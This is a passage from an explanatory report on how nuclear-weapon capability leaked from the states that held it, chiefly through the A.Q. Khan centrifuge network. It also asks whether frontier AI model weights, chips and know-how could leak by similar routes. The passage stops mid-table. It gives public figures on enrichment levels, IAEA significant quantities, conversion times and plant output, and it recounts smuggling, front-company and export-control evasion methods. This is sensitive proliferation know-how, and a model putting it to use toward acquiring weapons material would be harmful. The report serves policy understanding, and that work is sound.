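# How nuclear capability has leaked from the states that held it, and whether frontier AI could leak the same way

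## What a nuclear-armed state holds and how it can get out

Nuclear leakage occurs when nuclear-weapon capability, or part of it, passes from its authorised holder to someone the holder's rules exclude. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They guard the weapons and the means of making them about as closely as they guard anything, but leaks have still happened. A network around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to other states, and after 1991 thieves took weapons-usable material from former Soviet sites. A handful of companies now hold another rare and costly capability, the most advanced AI models, which raises the question of whether it could leak by the same routes. Answering that question first requires knowing what nuclear capability consists of.

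### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more nuclei. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain this explosive chain reaction.

Mined uranium cannot sustain the explosive chain reaction that a weapon needs. It is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope used to sustain the reaction, according to an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain the reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel containing up to 5%. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly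 enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use more than 90%.

A state that has enriched uranium for reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching it for a bomb, although those percentages make the two look further apart. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other 993 raises the uranium-235 share to 5%, removing another 105 raises it to 20%, and removing 27 more raises it to about 90%. This example ignores the uranium-235 that real plants discard along the way, but even with those losses, most of the work goes into reaching 5%.

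The gas centrifuge does this work almost everywhere. It is a cylinder that holds a gaseous uranium compound and spins very fast. The spin pushes the heavier uranium-238 slightly harder towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. The same kind of machine can produce uranium for power stations or for weapons, and a weapons plant can be much smaller than a civilian one. By the appendix's figures, Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has less than a hundredth of the capacity of the civilian plant at Almelo in the Netherlands.

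Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90% plutonium-239. Plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel is only 50–60% plutonium-239, but it can also be used in a weapon.

### Why material is the main barrier

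The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects nuclear sites, plans its inspections around two numbers. One is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out the making of a bomb. The other is the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal bomb components. The IAEA gives both in its safeguards glossary:

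| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| HEU metal | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU inside irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

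The conversion times assume that a state has already built its workshops, tested its processes and assembled every non-nuclear part of the device, so they cannot be used to estimate how fast a terrorist group could work. A state can do all of this preparation without handling any of the nuclear material that inspectors count, but making that material takes an industrial plant. A state that has prepared this way could finish a device within days of getting the material.

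*Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that Congress ordered from the US National Academies, concludes that the key to prevention is to deny access to a weapon, the material or the facility. It also expresses concern about how much technical information people can now find online. If so much is available, secrecy about designs protects less than it once did, and prevention depends more on controlling the material.

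The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections, not the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. The IAEA's budget helps explain the difference. Moore estimates that adopting the lower figure would require inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. A diversion below the IAEA's threshold could therefore still be enough for a weapon.

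### Who holds weapons and material

In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia and the United States hold almost 86% of the total. China has around 620 and is adding more. North Korea has perhaps 60, and enough material for at least 30 more. All of these figures are outside estimates, and they are getting harder to make because New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

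Guards can count warheads, but fissile material is harder to track because it exists by the tonne, as metal, powder, solution and scrap. The table gives stocks in tonnes at the beginning of 2025. The row for states without weapons comes from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of specialists. The other figures come from Kristensen and Korda's appendix, which IPFM members prepared.

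| Holder | HEU | HEU in or available for weapons | Separated plutonium | Plutonium in or available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 | 193 | 88 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| France | 29 | 25 | 105 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 | 14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| India | 6 | none (naval fuel) | 12 | 0.73 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
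| North Korea | uncertain | uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| States without weapons | about 4 | none | about 47 | none |
| World | about 1,240 | about 1,100 | about 565 | about 140 |

At 90% enrichment, the world's HEU amounts to roughly 45,000 significant quantities, and a thief would need only one of them. The estimate for Russia's weapons HEU has a margin of error of 120 tonnes either way, which is more than 4,000 significant quantities. Russia's own records may be much more accurate, but outsiders could not use the public figures to detect a theft.

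The stock will not shrink much soon, either. IPFM reports that India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material, that the United States ended its programme for disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and that Russia formally left its plutonium disposal agreement with the United States that October.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the exporters

The international system for containing all this consists of a treaty, an inspectorate and export rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire the weapons, and the five promise in return to move towards disarmament. That bargain looks shaky. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the treaty's review conference closed without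 an agreed document for the third time running. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA checks the non-weapon states' promise through safeguards, in which inspectors measure nuclear material, seal it, watch it with cameras and compare what they find with the state's records. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes three arrangements. Members without weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items, and the five recognised weapon states accept them on selected facilities that they offer voluntarily. To control exports, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members agree on lists of nuclear goods, and of dual-use goods with ordinary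 industrial purposes, that they will export only under conditions. The group has no enforcement body, so each government enforces the lists with its own licensing and customs officers, and a buyer can look for the country where they are weakest.

Most of the material in the table is not subject to international inspection. Of the 1,240 tonnes of HEU, only about 10 are under international safeguards or other monitoring. For plutonium, IPFM put the figure at 165 tonnes, still less than a third of the total. This is because the treaty is meant to catch states without nuclear weapons diverting material into secret programmes. A state such as Russia, Pakistan or the United States is solely responsible for protecting its military stores from thieves. It relies on guards, locks and material accountancy, which means measuring and recording nuclear material so that any loss appears in the records.

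Even where safeguards apply, they work only while inspectors can get in. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched up to 60% was 440.9 kg (PBS News, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025), or around ten significant quantities. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of what material is where. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

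### Four things that leak, and four stages

Fissile material, equipment, designs and people can all leave a nuclear-armed state. Material offers the most direct route to a bomb, since whoever gets enough of it can skip enrichment and reprocessing. It is also finite and can be weighed, and a thief who takes a kilogram leaves the owner with a kilogram less. Equipment, such as centrifuges and the machine tools that make their parts, lets the recipient produce material year after year, but only after a long and expensive effort to get it running. Many of the parts come from ordinary engineering firms, which is why export controls matter so much for equipment.

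Designs are drawings, specifications and calculations. Copying designs leaves the originals in the safe, so an audit finds nothing missing. People can carry designs in their heads, but they are mainly valuable for their tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing the work alongside others who know how and that documents never fully capture. For example, a newcomer can get a centrifuge's dimensions from a drawing but may not be able to tell from it why the last rotor crashed.

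A complete leak has four stages. It starts at a source, the site or institution that holds what is leaked, often with the help of an insider, someone with authorised access who takes it or passes it on. A carrier, such as a smuggler, a trading company or an employee changing jobs, then moves it to a recipient. Many leaks never reach the fourth stage, a working capability. The recipient may have too little material, the wrong parts, or nobody who can make the parts work.

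One old, unproved case would involve all four stages. Kristensen and Korda's appendix raises the possibility that Israel illicitly obtained some 300 kg of weapon-grade HEU from American stocks, no later than 1965. That is again around ten significant quantities. The final stage would have been the easy part, because Israel had a reactor at Dimona and its own scientists. Sixty years later, the first stage is still in doubt, because it is not certain that the source lost the material to Israel at all.

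The source is also the stage that matters most for terrorism, because a terrorist group cannot build an enrichment plant. It would need a finished weapon, or stolen material for an improvised nuclear device, which is a crude nuclear explosive made by a non-state group. The National Academies reason that, because states control almost all the weapons, material and design expertise, a terrorist nuclear attack requires a state's complicity, the failure of its controls, or the failure of the state itself. Complicity means that someone in authority hands over the weapon or material. Controls fail when a government is still standing but doesn't properly guard or account for what it holds. State failure was the fear in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up with its arsenal spread across several of its republics. The National Academies' executive summary combines the last two routes, which seems sensible,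 since a collapsing state is likely to lose control of its stores before it disappears.

### Why frontier AI invites the comparison

A current AI model is a very large network of simple calculations. Training adjusts the many billions of numbers inside it until the model performs well. The learned numbers, called the model weights, can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without repeating the training. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run models. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the most capable models of the day. These companies mostly sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights to themselves. A customer can still copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training a second model on them, which is called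 distillation. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, much as few states have built enrichment plants, and in both cases an expensive process produces something compact that others could use without repeating the process. The four things that leak also have rough counterparts in AI: weights for material, chips for equipment, training methods for designs, and researchers for weapon scientists. Governments also worry about what a recipient might do. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for models that could, for instance, make it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks. However, AI developers regularly publish capable models, whereas no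 state has ever made highly enriched uranium publicly available. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. Stealing frontier weights may therefore save a thief months of waiting, while stealing uranium saves years of industrial work. How much those months matter depends on what the newest models can do that the published ones cannot.

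## How the Khan network took centrifuge technology and sold it

Almost all the centrifuge technology that A.Q. Khan's network sold derived from designs Khan copied in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He took them for Pakistan's own bomb programme and found European suppliers who could build centrifuges from them. From the mid-1980s, he and those suppliers also sold equipment, designs and expertise to other states. Investigators have not reported any sale of fissile material.

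### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Khan grew up in Bhopal, India, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and went to Europe in 1961 to study metallurgy. In May 1972, with a new doctorate, he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, the European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited the Urenco plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. His employers allowed the visit although he had no clearance, and he went back many times.

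In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh, and in May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. The BBC correspondent Gordon Corera, who wrote a book on Khan, says in the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006) that Khan was told in reply to go back and spy. Late in 1974 Khan was given the job of translating German designs for two advanced centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to the designs for 16 days.

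Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan. Soon after joining FDO, he had begun asking technical questions unrelated to his own projects. In October 1975, after he reportedly asked more such questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland, FDO moved him off enrichment work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

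Laufer reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan because they wanted to keep monitoring him. Corera adds that people in the 1970s did not believe a developing country could master enrichment, so a spy who worked for one did not seem worth stopping. A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years. He won his appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors then gave up, since they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover any of the documents he had taken.

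### Buying the parts

The list of companies was probably as useful to Pakistan as the blueprints. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) point out in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that Pakistan's industry was too weak to make centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Khan now knew which firm made which part. Pakistan began buying while he was still at FDO. In August 1975, S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for the inverters that control centrifuge motors.

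Khan's people later visited Urenco's suppliers at home with Urenco's drawings and asked what a part would cost. Corera told the Carnegie Council that if a supplier said $1,000, Khan's people would offer $1,500. The extra money also gave the supplier a reason to keep quiet.

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan sole control of Pakistan's enrichment work. His laboratory, later renamed the Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), first enriched uranium in April 1978. Its first centrifuge was the P-1. Its second, the P-2, was adapted from the German G-2 and could spin twice as fast. Accounts of the P-1's origin differ. Laufer traces it to the G-1, but inspectors who saw Iran's copies in 2003 recognised a Dutch design. By Khan's account, KRL was producing enough highly enriched uranium for weapons by early 1983.

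The United States knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear procurement. It cut off aid in April 1979 because of the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States needed Pakistan as an ally. American administrations kept certifying to Congress every year that Pakistan had no bomb, even though, in Corera's view, it fairly obviously did. They tolerated a network that was buying for Pakistan's own weapons, and did not necessarily know that the same people had started selling to other countries.

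### From importer to exporter

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. KRL was also replacing its P-1s with P-2s, which left him with surplus old machines. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services apparently missed the change completely. From 1987 Khan and his colleagues openly published technical papers on centrifuges containing information that Western governments would have classified. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that the papers also served as advertising.

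Khan's first known offer of centrifuge technology was to Libya. He made it to a senior Libyan official at a meeting in January 1984, according to the IAEA's 2008 report on Libya's past nuclear programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The Libyans decided that the project was beyond their resources and turned him down.

Iran became the first major customer. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack 2012) traces the first contact, in 1985, to employees of Leybold-Heraeus, a German company that made equipment for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and drawing it off. The deal closed in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Iran paid about $3 million for a set of designs and also received a few sample centrifuges. Khan's representatives and several European businessmen attended without him, and he received less than a quarter of the money. Corera concludes that the sale was largely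 driven by the businessmen, who had already made money from Pakistan and gone looking for another buyer. The sellers also offered help with making weapon components, which Iran says it did not accept.

Iran struggled to build centrifuges from what it had bought and returned to the network in about 1993. It then received two containers of P-1 centrifuges, followed by drawings of the P-2 in 1995 or 1996. Iran says it held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999.

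Iraq got only as far as an offer. On 6 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its intelligence service wrote a one-page memo to the country's nuclear weapons programme about an intermediary who said he represented Khan. The intermediary promised a bomb design and help with enrichment, and said that a company Khan owned in Dubai could obtain materials from Western Europe. Pollack gives the price as $150 million and the delivery time as about three years. The weapons programme suspected a sting, but advised asking for a sample anyway. The Gulf War began three months later, and former leaders of the programme told inspectors that no sample came. UN inspectors found the papers in 1995 at a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Pakistan denied making the offer, and the investigation never settled whether the memo was authentic.

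North Korea paid at least partly in goods rather than money. In the 1990s, Khan sent it centrifuges and other equipment as part of a trade for a ballistic missile that KRL wanted. Outsiders know much less about these deals, including when they started, than about the network's other deals.

### The order from Libya

Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and agreed in 1991 to buy P-1 technology. Some drawings and components arrived, but a UN embargo in 1992 stopped the rest. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it. The network evidently drew on the same stock for all its customers.

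Libya renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for another 200. It received two P-2s in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 more and later raised the order to 10,000, along with all the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems that a plant needs. A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the network had agreed to make about a million parts.

Albright and Hinderstein estimate that such a plant could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Its ten thousand P-2s would deliver about 50,000 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort, each year. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 units, which gives 250 kg a year.

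The package also included a factory, code-named Workshop 1001, where Libya could make its own replacement centrifuges. The network trained Libyan staff and offered continuing technical help. It delivered about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, after earlier talk of 20 tonnes. The IAEA traced the cylinders' route but not their origin, and North Korea and Pakistan are both suspected sources.

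In late 2001 or early 2002 the network added documents for a nuclear weapon, including almost all the drawings. The design appears to be for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, which Pakistan had obtained from China in the early 1980s. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) suggests a commercial motive, since the design had no obvious link to Pakistan and could tempt a customer into buying the much more expensive centrifuges. Libya later gave the papers to inspectors, reportedly in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

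Libya reportedly paid the Khan network over $100 million. It received many boxes of components but no rotors for its P-2 centrifuges, so its large order yielded no complete machines.

### Who did what

The network's structure for its Libyan sales was fairly simple. The IAEA found that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries arranged the equipment and subcontracted its manufacture to firms in other countries. The agency lists 13 countries where these firms operated, including Germany, Switzerland, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey. In *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, MacCalman (2016) counts links to middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries. Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that about 50 people held important roles.

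Khan supplied the designs and, in the early deals, surplus machines from Pakistan. He could not fill the Libyan order that way because, as Albright told Pollack, people would have noticed if KRL's workshops had started making 10,000 P-2s for Libya. Khan gave the job to B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had taken over an uncle's trade in centrifuge equipment. Tahir first tried to make the parts in Dubai but could not find enough skilled workers. He considered Turkey and then settled on Malaysia. In December 2001 he signed a $13 million contract there with a company called SCOPE for 25,000 aluminium components, about one in forty of the parts Libya needed.

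Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had worked at Leybold-Heraeus, was responsible for the system that would feed gas into the Libyan plant and withdraw it. He used the firm of Gerhard Wisser, a German in South Africa, to build it. Turkish workshops made centrifuge parts. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supplied Khan since the 1970s, worked with his sons Urs and Marco. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *TPF 2014 123* (2014) describes valves and test modules produced in Dubai under Urs Tinner's direction, and lists training and the digitising of technical documents among the services that went with such parts.

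Most of the goods that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once. The city's free trade zone had few meaningful controls, so a supplier could truthfully name a buyer in Dubai and know nothing about where the shipment went next. Tahir ordered through front companies there, including Gulf Technical Industries, which the British businessman Peter Griffin had set up in June 2000. SCOPE's representatives later said they had believed their parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. According to Albright and Hinderstein, many suppliers really were ignorant, and many of the rest had no particular reason to check the story they were given.

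The export rules failed both inside and outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Malaysia was not a member, and its officials and companies had little experience recognising nuclear orders. South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced the rules poorly, and firms there could buy from other members with essentially no check on the end use. Europe's controls were stricter but did not cover everything the network needed. Workshop 1001 got most of its machine tools from or through Spain and Italy, and some of the equipment was not on any control list. This equipment was still adequate for making centrifuges because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions.

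Money explains most of the suppliers' conduct, though at least one gave another justification. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Griffin told the journalist Steve Coll that he had said to British customs investigators that the world is safer if everybody has "a big stick" than if only a couple of people do. Khan resented the states that had the bomb and told others they could not have it. Corera doubts that greed was Khan's main motive, since he could have grown rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own programme without the risk of exporting. Pollack puts more weight on vanity, and notes that Khan spent much of the money on schools, welfare projects and buildings that carried his name.

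### How the network ended

American and British intelligence agencies began to penetrate the network in the late 1990s, and by about 2000 they had a fairly good idea that Khan was supplying Libya. They then spent three years working out what to do. Officials considered covert action against plants in Malaysia but ruled it out. After September 2001 the United States again needed Pakistan's help, this time against al-Qaeda, and preparing for war in Iraq took up much of its attention.

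Khan's exposure began separately, in Iran, where IAEA inspectors visited the Natanz enrichment site in February 2003. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the site the previous year. One inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s and recognised the centrifuges. Inspectors then found traces of enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. Iran could either admit to secret enrichment or say where the machines came from. That October it named Pakistan and produced Khan's drawings.

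In early October, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-registered cargo ship bound for Libya, to Italy. It carried SCOPE's parts, enough for about 1,000 centrifuges by Laufer's count. The seizure gave the governments physical evidence, but the searchers missed centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also on board, even though the intelligence services had agents inside the network. In March 2004 a container from the same ship reached Libya, and Muammar Gaddafi's government reported it to the Americans and the IAEA.

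After secret negotiations with the CIA and Britain's MI6, Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programme. Corera calls this a lucky break for the people pursuing Khan. Early in 2004 US secretary of state Colin Powell telephoned Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, and warned him that Washington would make its evidence public within weeks. Pakistan detained Khan soon afterwards. On 4 February Khan confessed on television, in English, and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest.

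Few of the others went to prison for long. The table lists the main outcomes. These come from Albright and Rietz, except for the two Tinner brothers' terms, which come from DW (2012) and Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Designs, surplus machines, contacts with buyers | Pardon, then several years of house arrest |
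| B.S.A. Tahir | Orders, front companies and payments | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Gotthard Lerch | Gas-handling system for Libya | Five and a half years in Germany, of which he served two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Work for Lerch in South Africa | Terms of up to 18 years, reduced in effect to five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest |
| Friedrich Tinner | Supplier since the 1970s | Two years, suspended |
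| Urs Tinner | Component work in Dubai | 50 months, already served in custody |
| Marco Tinner | Family firm's finances | 41 months, already served in custody |

Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner's term as 2.4 years, probably a mistake for 3.4. They also list people who were never prosecuted, including Griffin, SCOPE's directors and half a dozen of Khan's closest associates. Prosecution was difficult partly because guilt was hard to prove. A manufacturer could say that the parts were for an oil company, and much of the evidence against him belonged to intelligence agencies that did not want to share it.

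### The Tinner files

The Tinners had changed sides before the network fell. On 18 June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. They are believed to have passed on information about the network and some centrifuge components not yet sent to Libya. They apparently did not tell the CIA that they also had nuclear weapon designs.

Swiss investigators found those designs after seizing the family's computers and papers in 2004. The computers held over 1,000 megabytes of encrypted information. When the investigators decrypted it, they found designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one in Libya's documents. Iran and North Korea had both struggled to make a warhead small enough for their missiles, and Albright judged that these designs would fit. In 2006 Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons expertise, asked the IAEA for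 help. The agency referred the Swiss to the United States or the other recognised nuclear-weapon states.

Albright writes that Pakistani officials were genuinely shocked when an IAEA official told them about the files, because they realised that the designs must have come from their own arsenal. But in public, Pakistan's foreign ministry stated that "no foreigner has any access to Pakistan's nuclear designs," according to Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

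On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of everything that investigators had seized from the Tinners. The president, Pascal Couchepin, later said the government wanted to keep the seized plans away from terrorists. *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, does not accept this explanation. The cabinet had used emergency powers, but it first seriously considered the danger 16 months after the justice ministry learned of the plans, and there was no specific threat at the time. The cabinet never discussed a US suggestion to hand the plans to a nuclear-weapon state and give Swiss prosecutors continued access to them. It expected that destroying the evidence would probably end the criminal case.

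That last point fits another explanation, that the cabinet wanted to hide the family's work for the CIA. Albright and Rietz believe that the government acted under American pressure and hoped the prosecution would collapse. A diplomat told Crail that a country able to protect its banks' secrets could surely "guard a few CDs." The evidence for this motive is circumstantial but fairly strong. A government worried only about the weapon designs could have destroyed those and kept the rest, but the cabinet had about 500 gigabytes destroyed, in some 900,000 files.

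Some copies of the Tinner documents escaped destruction. On 16 December 2008 a federal prosecutor came across 39 binders of them, including weapon plans, in the prosecution service's archive. *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010), by the Swiss parliament's oversight committees (the Commissions de gestion), explains how they got there. In 2006 the police photocopied the file for themselves and asked whether the prosecutors wanted a set too. An administrator accepted without telling the prosecutor in charge of the case. The office was short of space, so the binders went into the archive and everyone forgot about them. Copies sent to two federal courts also survived.

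The Swiss cabinet then wanted to destroy the most dangerous pages in the binders, while the investigating judge wanted to keep them all as evidence. In July 2009 cantonal police with a court order raided the federal criminal police in Bern and took a safe containing the key to the documents, DW reported. Prosecutors eventually got a version with filler text in place of the sensitive passages. The case closed in September 2012 with a plea bargain, which the judges accepted reluctantly because they feared that a full trial would collapse with so much evidence gone. In March 2013, once the judgments were final, officials destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The agency kept a few papers on enrichment.

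All of these copies were inside one government's offices, and nobody has a list of the copies elsewhere. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so investigators can count only the copies they find. Corera reports that members of the network began burning their designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002. According to Crail, investigators reportedly found the same advanced warhead design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The IAEA concluded that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, including weapon designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the Tinners' files, but public evidence doesn't settle whether Iran or North Korea did. Albright and Rietz suspected in 2012 that the Tinners still had some of the files.

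The list of known customers may be incomplete. The IAEA found records of shipments that did not match anything it had recovered, and people in the network used to speak of a "fourth customer." Pollack proposes that this was India, Pakistan's enemy. India's newer centrifuge closely resembles the G-2, and Wisser supplied India's programme as well as Khan's. This makes it plausible that the technology leaked to India through the network's businessmen, but it does not show that Khan agreed to it. Pollack's case that Khan did agree rests largely on the shifting stories Khan told his interrogators.

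### How far Pakistan was responsible

Khan gave several incompatible accounts of who was behind the sales. On 10 December 2003, expecting arrest, he wrote a letter for his wife to keep, claiming that he had sent drawings and components to Iran at the request of a top general, and that another general had accepted a $3 million North Korean bribe through him and then told him to supply machines. Eight weeks later he took all the blame on television. In 2008 he said that the confession had not been voluntary and that Western suppliers were the real proliferators. He later told an interviewer that a military agency had written the statement and that he had contributed only the phrase about acting "in good faith." By 2011 he was blaming Tahir's late uncle.

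Each version suited Khan's position at the time. He wrote the letter to protect himself from the generals, confessed in exchange for a pardon, and gave the later interviews to try to repair his reputation. None of them is strong evidence on its own, and Pakistan has withheld much of the evidence that could be used to check them. It allowed foreign investigators to submit only written questions to Khan, who died in 2021.

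Pakistan's official position was that Khan was a rogue. The sales to Libya are the best evidence for this. Khan had the parts made in other countries, where his own government was less likely to notice, and Tahir handled the money in Dubai. The network kept working for Libya after Khan lost control of KRL in March 2001. If Albright's account is right, the Tinner files shocked Pakistani officials, which also suggests that nobody had authorised the sale of the newer warhead designs.

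At the other extreme, Weiss sees considerable evidence that the highest levels of Pakistan's government approved the network. The strongest case for this view is North Korea, because the Pakistani state got a missile that could carry a warhead in exchange. Khan made at least 13 trips to North Korea, accompanied by military personnel from KRL, and programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from normal export controls. In 1996 Pakistan was also running out of foreign currency, which would have made barter attractive. Khan claimed that Jehangir Karamat, then chief of the army staff, knew about the exchange. Karamat and Musharraf's government both denied it. Corera thinks that officials had a pretty good idea of what was going on but may never have given an order, and that they left Khan free to do whatever it took to get the missile they wanted.

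The possibility between these two is that officials tolerated Khan's freelancing, and the evidence here is mostly about what they chose not to pursue. Soon after Musharraf took power in 1999, Pakistani investigators compiled a dossier on Khan's houses and the $8 million in his bank accounts, and found hints that he was doing business with other countries. Musharraf has admitted that suspected proliferation was a critical factor in removing Khan from KRL, yet he gave Khan an honorary title and took no further action. Khan was a national hero, and a serious inquiry could have disrupted Pakistan's own weapons programme, which still depended on foreign parts.

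A study reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concluded that Khan was both an independent operator and an agent of the state, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances." The evidence supports that conclusion, and the balance varied by customer. Pakistani officials probably knew about his dealings with North Korea and may have approved them. In Libya's case, Khan was probably acting for himself and his partners. The government was at fault for putting him in sole charge of an enrichment programme with no outside oversight, and then for letting him go quietly when it became suspicious. Iran falls somewhere between. Khan's claim about the general is uncorroborated, but Pakistan and Iran are suspected of having signed a secret nuclear cooperation agreement in 1986 or 1987, just as the network was making its first sale.

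## Why the same purchases gave Libya, Iran and North Korea different results

Libya placed the Khan network's largest known order but never enriched any uranium. Iran began in 1987 with drawings and parts of two centrifuges, and announced its first enrichment 19 years later. North Korea, whose purchases are the least well documented, showed American visitors a hall of 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. All three worked from Pakistani designs, so their results must have differed because of what else each country received and what it could do with it.

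A state that has bought centrifuge parts and drawings still has to do a lot of work to build an enrichment plant. It has to assemble one centrifuge that spins at full speed without breaking, then make or buy hundreds more that behave the same way. It has to connect them into cascades and keep the cascades running when individual machines fail. It also has to feed them uranium hexafluoride, which in practice means owning a chemical plant that makes it.

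### What arrived and what the buyers built

The entries for Libya and Iran come mostly from IAEA reports, and those for North Korea mostly from *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known delivery | 1991: P-1 drawings and some components | 1987: P-1 drawings and parts of two machines | 1990s: centrifuges, number uncertain |
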